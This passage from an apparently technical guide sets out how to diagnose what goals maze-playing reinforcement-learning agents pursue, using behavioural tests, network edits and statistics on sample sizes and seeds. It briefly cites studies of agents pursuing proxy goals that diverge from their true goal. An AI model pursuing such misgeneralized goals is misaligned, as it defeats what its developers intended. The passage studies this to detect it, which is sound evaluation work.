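| Internal edit that weakens the response to yellow | Loses interest in yellow in the corner | Chooses the corner more often | No change |

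An agent drawn to yellow and to corners would usually reach a red object in the corner, so it would not produce the 30% in the constructed table, but it could easily produce a negative contrast in another test.

If an agent seems to have little interest in either object, the tester needs a control. The agent may reach neither object because it is indifferent to both, because its drives cancel, or because it can't find its way. For this reason, Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preferences against its capabilities. The tester can check capability by putting the training object alone in the same maze, in the same position.

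In an open room, the agent's path may show that both objects attract it. *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* describes how flies and locusts faced with two options first head between them, then suddenly commit to one. An agent that takes such a path is probably responding to both objects at once. A direct path to one object is less informative, since the stronger drive alone may produce it.

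Varying the distances shows how the agent weighs one drive against the other. For each path length to the yellow object, the tester finds the path length to the corner at which the agent chooses each half the time. If the drives have fixed values and the agent only discounts them, this balance occurs at a fixed difference between the two path lengths. With a discount factor of 0.95, an object worth 1 balances a corner worth 0.8 when the object is about 4 steps farther away, whether the corner is 5 steps away or 25. A switch would produce an abrupt change at one distance and little change elsewhere.

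The tester should also vary path length and straight-line distance separately. Mini and colleagues show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different walls, and the agent was far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer route. They were less sure that straight-line distance had an effect of its own. A larger set of such mazes could settle whether it does.

If an agent dithers because two features attract it, removing one of them should stop the dithering. The tester can take away the yellow object, or fill the corner with a wall so that it no longer looks like a corner. The agent should then walk straight to the remaining feature. If it still dithers, the cause is more likely poor navigation than a conflict between the two attractions.

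To interpret reversals, the tester needs a comparison like the rats' journey home. The tester counts how often the agent approaches a red object in the corner and then moves away, and does the same with a yellow object in the same place. More reversals near the red object suggest an aversion that grows at close range. A context-dependent goal could also cause them if approaching the corner closes a gate. To distinguish these explanations, the tester can start the agent at several distances from the red object. Opposed drives should make the agent stop at roughly the same distance wherever it starts, so an agent that starts next to the object should back away and then stop.

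### Weakening one drive inside the network

Behavioural tests change the scene, which may change more than one drive, but a tester can edit the network without changing the scene. For an agent drawn to yellow and to corners, the tester could record a layer's activity with the object yellow and with the object grey, then subtract the difference from that layer's activity during new episodes. If yellow has its own drive, yellow objects outside the corner should no longer attract the agent, while it should go to red objects in the corner as often as before. When the yellow object and the corner are in different places, the agent should choose the corner more often and waste fewer steps.

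The edit may hide the colour from the agent, as the cheese vector seems to have hidden the cheese. A probe trained to read the object's colour from a later layer can help test this. If the probe still identifies yellow after the edit but the agent no longer seeks it, the edit has probably weakened the drive towards yellow rather than the agent's perception of it.

The tester also needs to compare the edit with random changes of the same size. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tried to steer the robot policy π0.5 towards red or yellow bags of chips by strengthening internal directions associated with each colour. In 10 runs per condition, the robot did not consistently move towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

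A failed edit is weak evidence that a drive is absent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect on an agent that reached the cheese in most mazes, perhaps because the network already represented the cheese as strongly as it could. A successful edit can also mislead, because it may push the network into states that never occur in normal episodes. The Cape Town thesis raises this concern about its own offsets, which reliably redirected the agent but may not work through the mechanism that normally selects its target. Small edits that keep activity within its usual range are less likely to mislead, and the tester can increase them gradually to see whether the balance between the two targets shifts smoothly.

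## Combining the follow-up tests

Single-object scenes remove an interaction if the agent has a binding failure, but they can also remove one by raising every reach rate towards 100%. For most of the other manipulations, too, several explanations predict the same result. Running the whole set can distinguish the explanations better, because each predicts a different pattern of results across the tests.

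### Predicted results

The agents in the table below are like those used for the constructed table. The "scale" agent adds a value for yellow to a value for the corner. The context-dependent agent seeks yellow only beside two walls, and the agent with competing drives is drawn to the corner and averse to red. From the third row on, the paths in every scene are equally long and the objects are visible, so the agent with a single-feature goal should no longer show an interaction. Orange resembles yellow but is worth less to an agent that seeks yellow.

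| Change | Scale | Single-feature goal | Conjunctive goal | Context-dependent goal | Binding failure | Competing drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duller comparison object | One additive curve fits old and new rates | No additive curve fits | No additive curve fits | No additive curve fits | No additive curve fits | An additive curve may fit |
| Equal paths, all objects visible | Interaction remains | Interaction vanishes | Interaction remains | Interaction remains | Interaction remains | Interaction remains |
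| Test object alone | Interaction may change size | No interaction | Interaction remains | Interaction remains | Interaction vanishes | Interaction remains |
| Yellow and red swap places outside the corner | Follows yellow | Follows yellow | Ignores the swap | Ignores the swap | Follows yellow only if the objects are far apart | Avoids red |
| Yellow elsewhere, blue in the corner | Goes to either | Goes to yellow | Little interest in either | Little interest in either | Goes to yellow if the objects are far apart | Goes to blue |
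| Two walls added beside an object elsewhere | Little change | Little change | Little change | Prefers yellow there | Little change | Little change |
| Orange replaces yellow | Interaction may shrink | No interaction | Interaction vanishes | Interaction shrinks | Interaction shrinks | Interaction remains |

Some agents fit two columns. An agent whose drives simply add up, for instance, belongs in both the first and the last.

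### The order of the tests

The tester should begin with scale, distance and visibility, because they can distort every later result. An agent can't follow a colour swap between objects that are missing from its image, and a long walk can make it seem uninterested in an object. These checks also take little work, since the tester can calculate path lengths and inspect images without running the agent, and can introduce a new comparison object without changing the rest of the scene.

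Single-object scenes and attribute swaps come next, because the tester needs to know how well the agent binds colours to objects before splitting the features across separate objects. Once they are split, an agent may ignore the yellow object because it doesn't value yellow there or because it has attributed the colour to the other object.

The context test comes last, after the split scene has shown whether the agent has a drive towards corners. An agent with that drive might go to a square with two new walls whatever the object's colour, because the walls may make the square look like a corner. Context tests also need the most data, and they matter mainly if the agent still appears to have a conjunctive goal.

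At every step, the tester has to check that the agent can still navigate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this by scoring their agents on levels where the true and proxy goals agree, and by measuring how well the agents achieved the proxy goal where the two differ. Nearly all the agents did well where the goals agree. The exceptions were agents given ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game on distinguishing levels only, which never saw a level with few keys and many chests.

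### The running example, worked twice

Suppose two agents, A and B, both produce the constructed table. The tester uses 800 levels per cell and decides in advance to treat any contrast between −0.10 and +0.10 as negligible. The results below are also constructed. Where a result has four numbers, they are the reach rates for yellow in the corner, yellow elsewhere, red in the corner and red elsewhere, in that order.

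| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 90, 35, 30, 25% | 90, 35, 30, 25% |
| Duller comparison object | 99, 58, 76, 71% | 99, 75, 76, 71% |
| Equal paths, all objects visible | 88, 36, 29, 26% | 91, 34, 31, 25% |
| Test object alone | 97, 96, 62, 60% | 97, 66, 62, 60% |
| Swap outside the corner, objects close together | Chooses yellow 48% | Chooses yellow 57% |
| Swap outside the corner, objects far apart | Chooses yellow 87% | Chooses yellow 58% |
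| Yellow elsewhere, blue in the corner | Yellow 85%, blue 7%, neither 8% | Yellow 30%, blue 28%, neither 42% |
| Two walls added beside an object elsewhere | Yellow 36%, red 26% | Yellow 89%, red 30% |

The results with the duller comparison object rule out additive values for both agents, whatever the shape of the choice curve. If values were additive, switching to the duller object would raise the relative value of every test object by one fixed amount, and moving a test object into the corner would raise it by another. Both agents reach yellow objects elsewhere less often with the duller object (58% and 75%) than they reach yellow objects in the corner with the old one (90%), so the switch would have to add less value than the corner. But they reach red objects elsewhere more often with the duller object (71%) than they reach red objects in the corner with the old one (30%), so the switch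 would also have to add more value than the corner, which is a contradiction.

When the paths are equal in length and the objects are visible, the contrast is still 0.49 for agent A and 0.51 for agent B, so distance and visibility explain almost none of the interaction.

The agents' results differ when the test object is alone. Agent A's contrast is 0.97 − 0.96 − 0.62 + 0.60 = −0.01, with a 90% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.03, which is within the negligible range. A ceiling effect can't explain this result, even though the yellow rates are close to 100%, because an agent that valued yellow only in the corner would have reached yellow objects elsewhere about as often as red ones. When yellow and red swap places outside the corner, agent A follows the colour only if the objects are far apart. It also goes to the yellow object when a blue one is in the corner. The tester can conclude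 that agent A seeks yellow everywhere and misassigns colours when objects are close together.

Agent B still has a contrast of 0.29 when the test object is the only one present. Moving the objects apart does not help it follow the swap, so it doesn't have agent A's problem. It responds little to a blue object in the corner, which rules out a strong drive towards corners. So far, it looks like an agent with a conjunctive goal.

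The wall tests change that diagnosis, because Agent B treats an object beside two walls outside the corner almost the same as one in the corner. If opening up the corner's walls also lowers the rates there to 26% for yellow and 24% for red, then the agent's preference for yellow depends on the walls and not on the corner. In another test, the agent reaches orange objects 65% of the time beside two walls and 25% of the time elsewhere, so the walls affect more than one colour. A reasonable summary is that the agent seeks yellow and, less strongly, orange when there are two walls. As explained earlier, a conjunctive goal with a separate value for each colour beside walls would be equivalent.

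### Shape and count

The same order works when the features are shape and count. Suppose an agent reaches three gems 85% of the time, one gem 55%, and either one or three stars 25%, which gives a contrast of 0.30. The tester first puts the nearest object in each group at the same distance, matches the area the groups cover, and corrects for accidental contact. If the contrast only falls to 0.29, distance, area and accidental contact were not responsible for it.

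Groups of identical objects carry little risk of binding errors, so the tester can next separate the features by putting one gem in one place and three stars in another. Suppose the agent usually goes to the gem, which suggests that a larger number of objects doesn't attract it by itself. Suppose it also reaches four gems 89% of the time and five gems 92%, so it isn't looking for exactly three. To test whether the number of objects in the scene acts as a context cue, the tester leaves the single gem where it is and adds two stars in a distant part of the maze. If the agent still reaches the gem about 55% of the time, that number doesn't determine whether it pursues gems. The simplest conclusion is that the agent collects gems and values three gems more than one.

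If the agent had reached five gems only 40% of the time, the tester would have continued with the mixed groups of gems and stars described earlier.

### How many episodes

With independent episodes, the standard error of the interaction contrast is

SE = √[ p11(1 − p11)/n11 + p10(1 − p10)/n10 + p01(1 − p01)/n01 + p00(1 − p00)/n00 ],

where each n is the number of episodes in that cell. The true contrast has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero for the usual 5% test to detect it 80% of the time. If all four rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the standard error is 1/√n. A contrast of 0.10 therefore needs 2.8/√n = 0.10, or n = 784 episodes per cell. At the rates in the constructed table, about 560 would be enough. Halving the contrast quadruples the number.

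*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that the smallest cell dominates this error. Suppose a tester starts with 784 episodes per cell and has to drop all but 100 from one cell because the object was invisible. The standard error rises from 0.036 to 0.059, although the tester has lost less than a quarter of the data.

Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the standard error of the interaction contrast is twice that of a main effect. If the contrast is also half as large as the main effect, the tester needs 4² = 16 times as many episodes to detect it with the same power. The factor is 4 if the two are equally large and 1 if the contrast is twice the main effect. In the constructed table, the contrast is 50 points and the main effect of colour is 35, so the factor is (2 × 35/50)², or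 about 2.

An underpowered test can also mislead when its result is significant. A test with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for a contrast half that size, and the estimates of the contrast that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) analysed a real experiment of this kind in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*. Researchers emailed 96 lawyers to ask for legal help, using names and details that signalled the sender's race, gender and income. Each of the eight combinations went to 12 lawyers. Senders who appeared to be white got a reply 18.75 percentage points more often (p = 0.041). The estimated interaction between gender and income was 10.4 percentage points on a scale that halves the contrast, but the experiment had only a 21% chance of detecting an effect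 of that size. It would have needed about 768 lawyers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effects of race, gender and this interaction together.

The experiment also tested seven effects. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, raises the p-value for race to 0.29. A tester who runs every test in the prediction table has the same multiple-comparisons problem, and should decide beforehand which comparisons will settle the diagnosis.

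### What matched levels save

Some mazes are harder than others, and a tester can remove much of this variation by using the same levels in all four cells. The tester calculates the contrast for each level from its four outcomes, then divides the standard deviation of these contrasts by the square root of the number of levels to get the standard error. If outcomes in every pair of cells have correlation ρ and all cells have equal variance, matching multiplies the variance of the contrast by 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, 392 matched levels give the same precision as 784 unmatched levels per cell.

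The reduction in error comes from the pairs of cells that the contrast subtracts from each other, such as yellow in the corner and red in the corner. A correlation between cells with the same sign, such as yellow in the corner and red elsewhere, increases the error, so matching only those two cells would be worse than matching none. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), which studies shared random draws in the training of language-model agents, gives a counterexample to the claim that sharing them always reduces variance. Even with the same draws, different actions can lead agents into different situations.

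Matched runs may not get the same level if one random-number generator controls everything. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of two networks of different sizes, which use up different amounts of random numbers before the program draws the first level. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators solves this. Adding a second object to a maze could cause the same problem if the program draws the object's position before it builds the walls.

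Repeating a level is less useful than adding a new one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that if the difficulty of test questions is spread evenly between impossible and trivial, unlimited repeats would remove at most two thirds of the variance. Treating related items as independent also makes the error bars too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. So ten episodes on each of 80 levels are not equivalent to 800 independent episodes, and the tester should calculate the standard error across levels.

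The tester can make more levels of equal difficulty by reflecting or rotating existing mazes, which preserves every path length. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found no significant change in a language-model agent's success rate when mazes were reflected, rotated or transposed, or when the start and goal were swapped (300 pairs for each). A maze agent trained on one corner may well react differently, so the tester should keep track of which corner is which.

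### Why transfer tests need more data

A transfer test measures whether a cue changes the effect of colour as much for new objects as for familiar ones. For example, if two walls strengthen an agent's preference for yellow rings over red rings, they might or might not do so equally for gems. To find out, the tester calculates the interaction contrast between walls and colour for each shape, then takes the difference between the two contrasts. This difference is a three-way interaction between walls, colour and shape, and it involves eight cells.

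If all the rates are near 50%, the standard error of this difference is √2/√n. Detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes 1,568 episodes per cell, or 12,544 in total, compared with 3,136 for the original contrast. When two sets of scenes share the same red objects, as in the test of yellow and orange, the red cells cancel out of the difference, so the tester needs only four cells to compare how the walls affect the two colours.

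The same arithmetic applies whenever a tester asks whether a manipulation has removed an effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a first study with 80% power and a follow-up that tests whether some condition eliminates the effect. With the same number of participants per cell, the follow-up has 51% power. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs four times as many participants per cell. The blog also warns against the common shortcut of inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. So a tester should directly compare the contrasts before and after a manipulation.

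### Pooling over training seeds

The experiments on colour channels showed that agents from the same training procedure can have different preferences, so the tester has to decide how to combine their results. On the probability scale, the contrast of the pooled rates equals the mean of the agents' contrasts, provided each agent has the same number of episodes in every cell. But this mean can hide opposite interactions. An "and" agent, which reaches an object only if it has both features, has a contrast of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. An "or" agent, which needs just one feature, has a contrast of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Pooled in equal numbers, they reach objects with both features 100% of the time, objects with one feature 50% and objects with neither 0%. The pooled contrast is zero, so the population looks additive although neither agent is.

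Log-odds can also mislead because the contrast of the pooled rates may not equal the average of the agents' contrasts. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives a medical example in which the odds ratio for a whole population is almost twice the odds ratio in either of its two subgroups.

Pooling reach rates across agents can produce an interaction that none of the agents has. For example, one agent might have baseline log-odds of −4 and gain 4 from each feature, while another stays at −4 whatever the object. Both are additive, so each has a log-odds contrast of zero. Their pooled reach rates are 1.8% with neither feature, 25.9% with one and 50% with both, which gives a log-odds contrast of −1.9. The tester should therefore calculate the log-odds contrast for each agent before combining the results.

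Estimating how many agents show the interaction is often more informative. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* recommends this approach for psychology, where researchers test for an effect in each person and then estimate how common it is. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method also works for neural networks. The raw count needs a correction for the test's errors. If 30 of 100 agents show a significant contrast, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the estimated share of agents with a real interaction is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or one third.

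### One agent or a training procedure

Many episodes with a single agent can support a precise claim about that agent, but they provide little evidence about what the same training would produce next time. To make this distinction for BERT, an early language model, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 new copies in *The MultiBERTs*. The copies differed from one another only in their starting weights and the order of the training data, so researchers could distinguish effects of the training procedure from quirks of the original model. On one benchmark, the original BERT did better than all 25. Chance and small differences in training may both have contributed.

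Sellam and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling both the seeds and the test items. To see why the seeds matter, suppose the contrasts of agents trained by one procedure with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.30. Testing one agent on 5,000 episodes per cell estimates the procedure's average contrast with a standard error of about 0.30. Testing 50 agents on 100 episodes per cell uses the same number of episodes but reduces the standard error to about 0.045.

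A few seeds can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026) trained each baseline method with 20 seeds. The confidence interval for the final score typically narrowed from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two of the eight tasks, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to be similar.

Even if every tested agent gives the same result, the next one may differ. According to *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), if all 50 seeds succeed at a task, the 95% interval for the probability that a new seed will succeed is 92.9% to 100%. By the same calculation, if all 50 agents from a procedure have a conjunctive goal, up to about 7% of future agents could still have a different goal.

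Brown and Young trained 298 agents, each with a different training history, and used only one seed per history. Their data are good evidence about those agents and about trends across many histories, but weak evidence about any single history, such as training on a red cross alone. The researchers argue that similar histories partly make up for the missing seeds.

### Calibration on agents with known goals

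Before trusting the sequence of tests, a tester should try it on agents whose goals are known. Training alone can't guarantee a known goal, so a good first step is to write simple programs that choose objects according to explicit values and then walk to them. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on goal recognition (inferring an agent's goal from its moves), similarly tests its methods on agents that take the shortest route to a known goal and on others that systematically prefer certain routes. A maze calibration should also include agents with route preferences, because an agent that likes to walk along walls could seem to like corners.

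The tester can write a program for each column of the prediction table. They can easily imitate a binding failure by taking a program that seeks yellow and swapping two objects' colours in its input in a fixed share of scenes. For the scale column, a program with additive values can start right next to the test object in a quarter of scenes.

The next agents to test should be trained networks, because their errors are messier than those of programs. For a conjunctive goal, the tester could reward only yellow objects in corners and penalise both yellow objects elsewhere and other objects in corners. For a gate, a lamp could control which of several targets gives reward. Training an agent in two stages on unrelated objects should give it two drives. None of these methods is certain to produce the intended goal, so each kind of agent needs many seeds and many levels where the intended goal and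 its alternatives would lead to different behaviour. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) describes a public library of agents pre-trained on known goals for testing goal-recognition methods. A similar library of maze agents would let researchers compare their diagnoses.

The calibration also needs a case with no difference to find. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Similarly, the tester can run the whole sequence twice on the same maze agent and count how often the two diagnoses differ.

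The results belong in a confusion matrix, a table of how often agents of each true kind receive each diagnosis. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* illustrates this with five models of how people choose between two slot machines. The researchers simulated choices from each model and checked which model fitted them best. The most complex model, which combined two of the others, fitted best for only 30% of the datasets it had generated. But when it did fit best, it had generated the data 97% of the time, assuming that all five models were equally common beforehand. By contrast, the method always recognised random choice, but a diagnosis of random choice was correct only 54% of the time.

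The reliability of a diagnosis therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is. Suppose the sequence identifies 80% of agents with a binding failure but also gives that diagnosis to 10% of agents with a conjunctive goal. If conjunctive goals are nine times as common as binding failures, a diagnosis of binding failure is correct only 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 47% of the time. Reliability also depends on how random the agents' choices are. In the slot-machine example, the models were much easier to tell apart when their choices were less random, so calibration agents should choose about as randomly as the agents the tester wants to diagnose.

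### Mixtures and other unresolved cases

Even perfect calibration can't distinguish between descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every available scene, such as a gate on an object's position and a conjunctive goal. The sequence also can't identify an explanation that nobody has included, and the result will be the closest column, however poor the match. The tester should therefore use the diagnosis to predict reach rates in some new scenes before running them, and reject the diagnosis if the predictions are far off.

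A more common difficulty is that an interaction can have several causes at once. An agent could have a weak conjunctive goal and also misassign colours in crowded scenes. If its contrast falls from 0.50 to 0.20 when the test object is alone, binding failure probably explains some of the interaction. But the tester can't conclude that it explains 60% of the interaction, because removing the other object also changes the baseline, which changes the size of any remaining interaction.

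An agent may also switch between goals from one episode to the next. Suppose it strongly prefers a yellow object elsewhere to the grey one in half of its episodes, with log-odds of +4, and the grey one in the other half, with log-odds of −4. It reaches the yellow object 50% of the time, as would an agent that is indifferent between the two. Replacing the grey object with one worth 2 log-odds units less raises the indifferent agent's rate to 88%, but the switching agent's rate only to 56%. A tester who tries several comparison objects can therefore detect a mixture this extreme. With log-odds of +1 and −1, the switching agent's rate would be 84%, against 88% for the indifferent agent, and telling them apart with 80% power would take about 1,200 episodes per agent.
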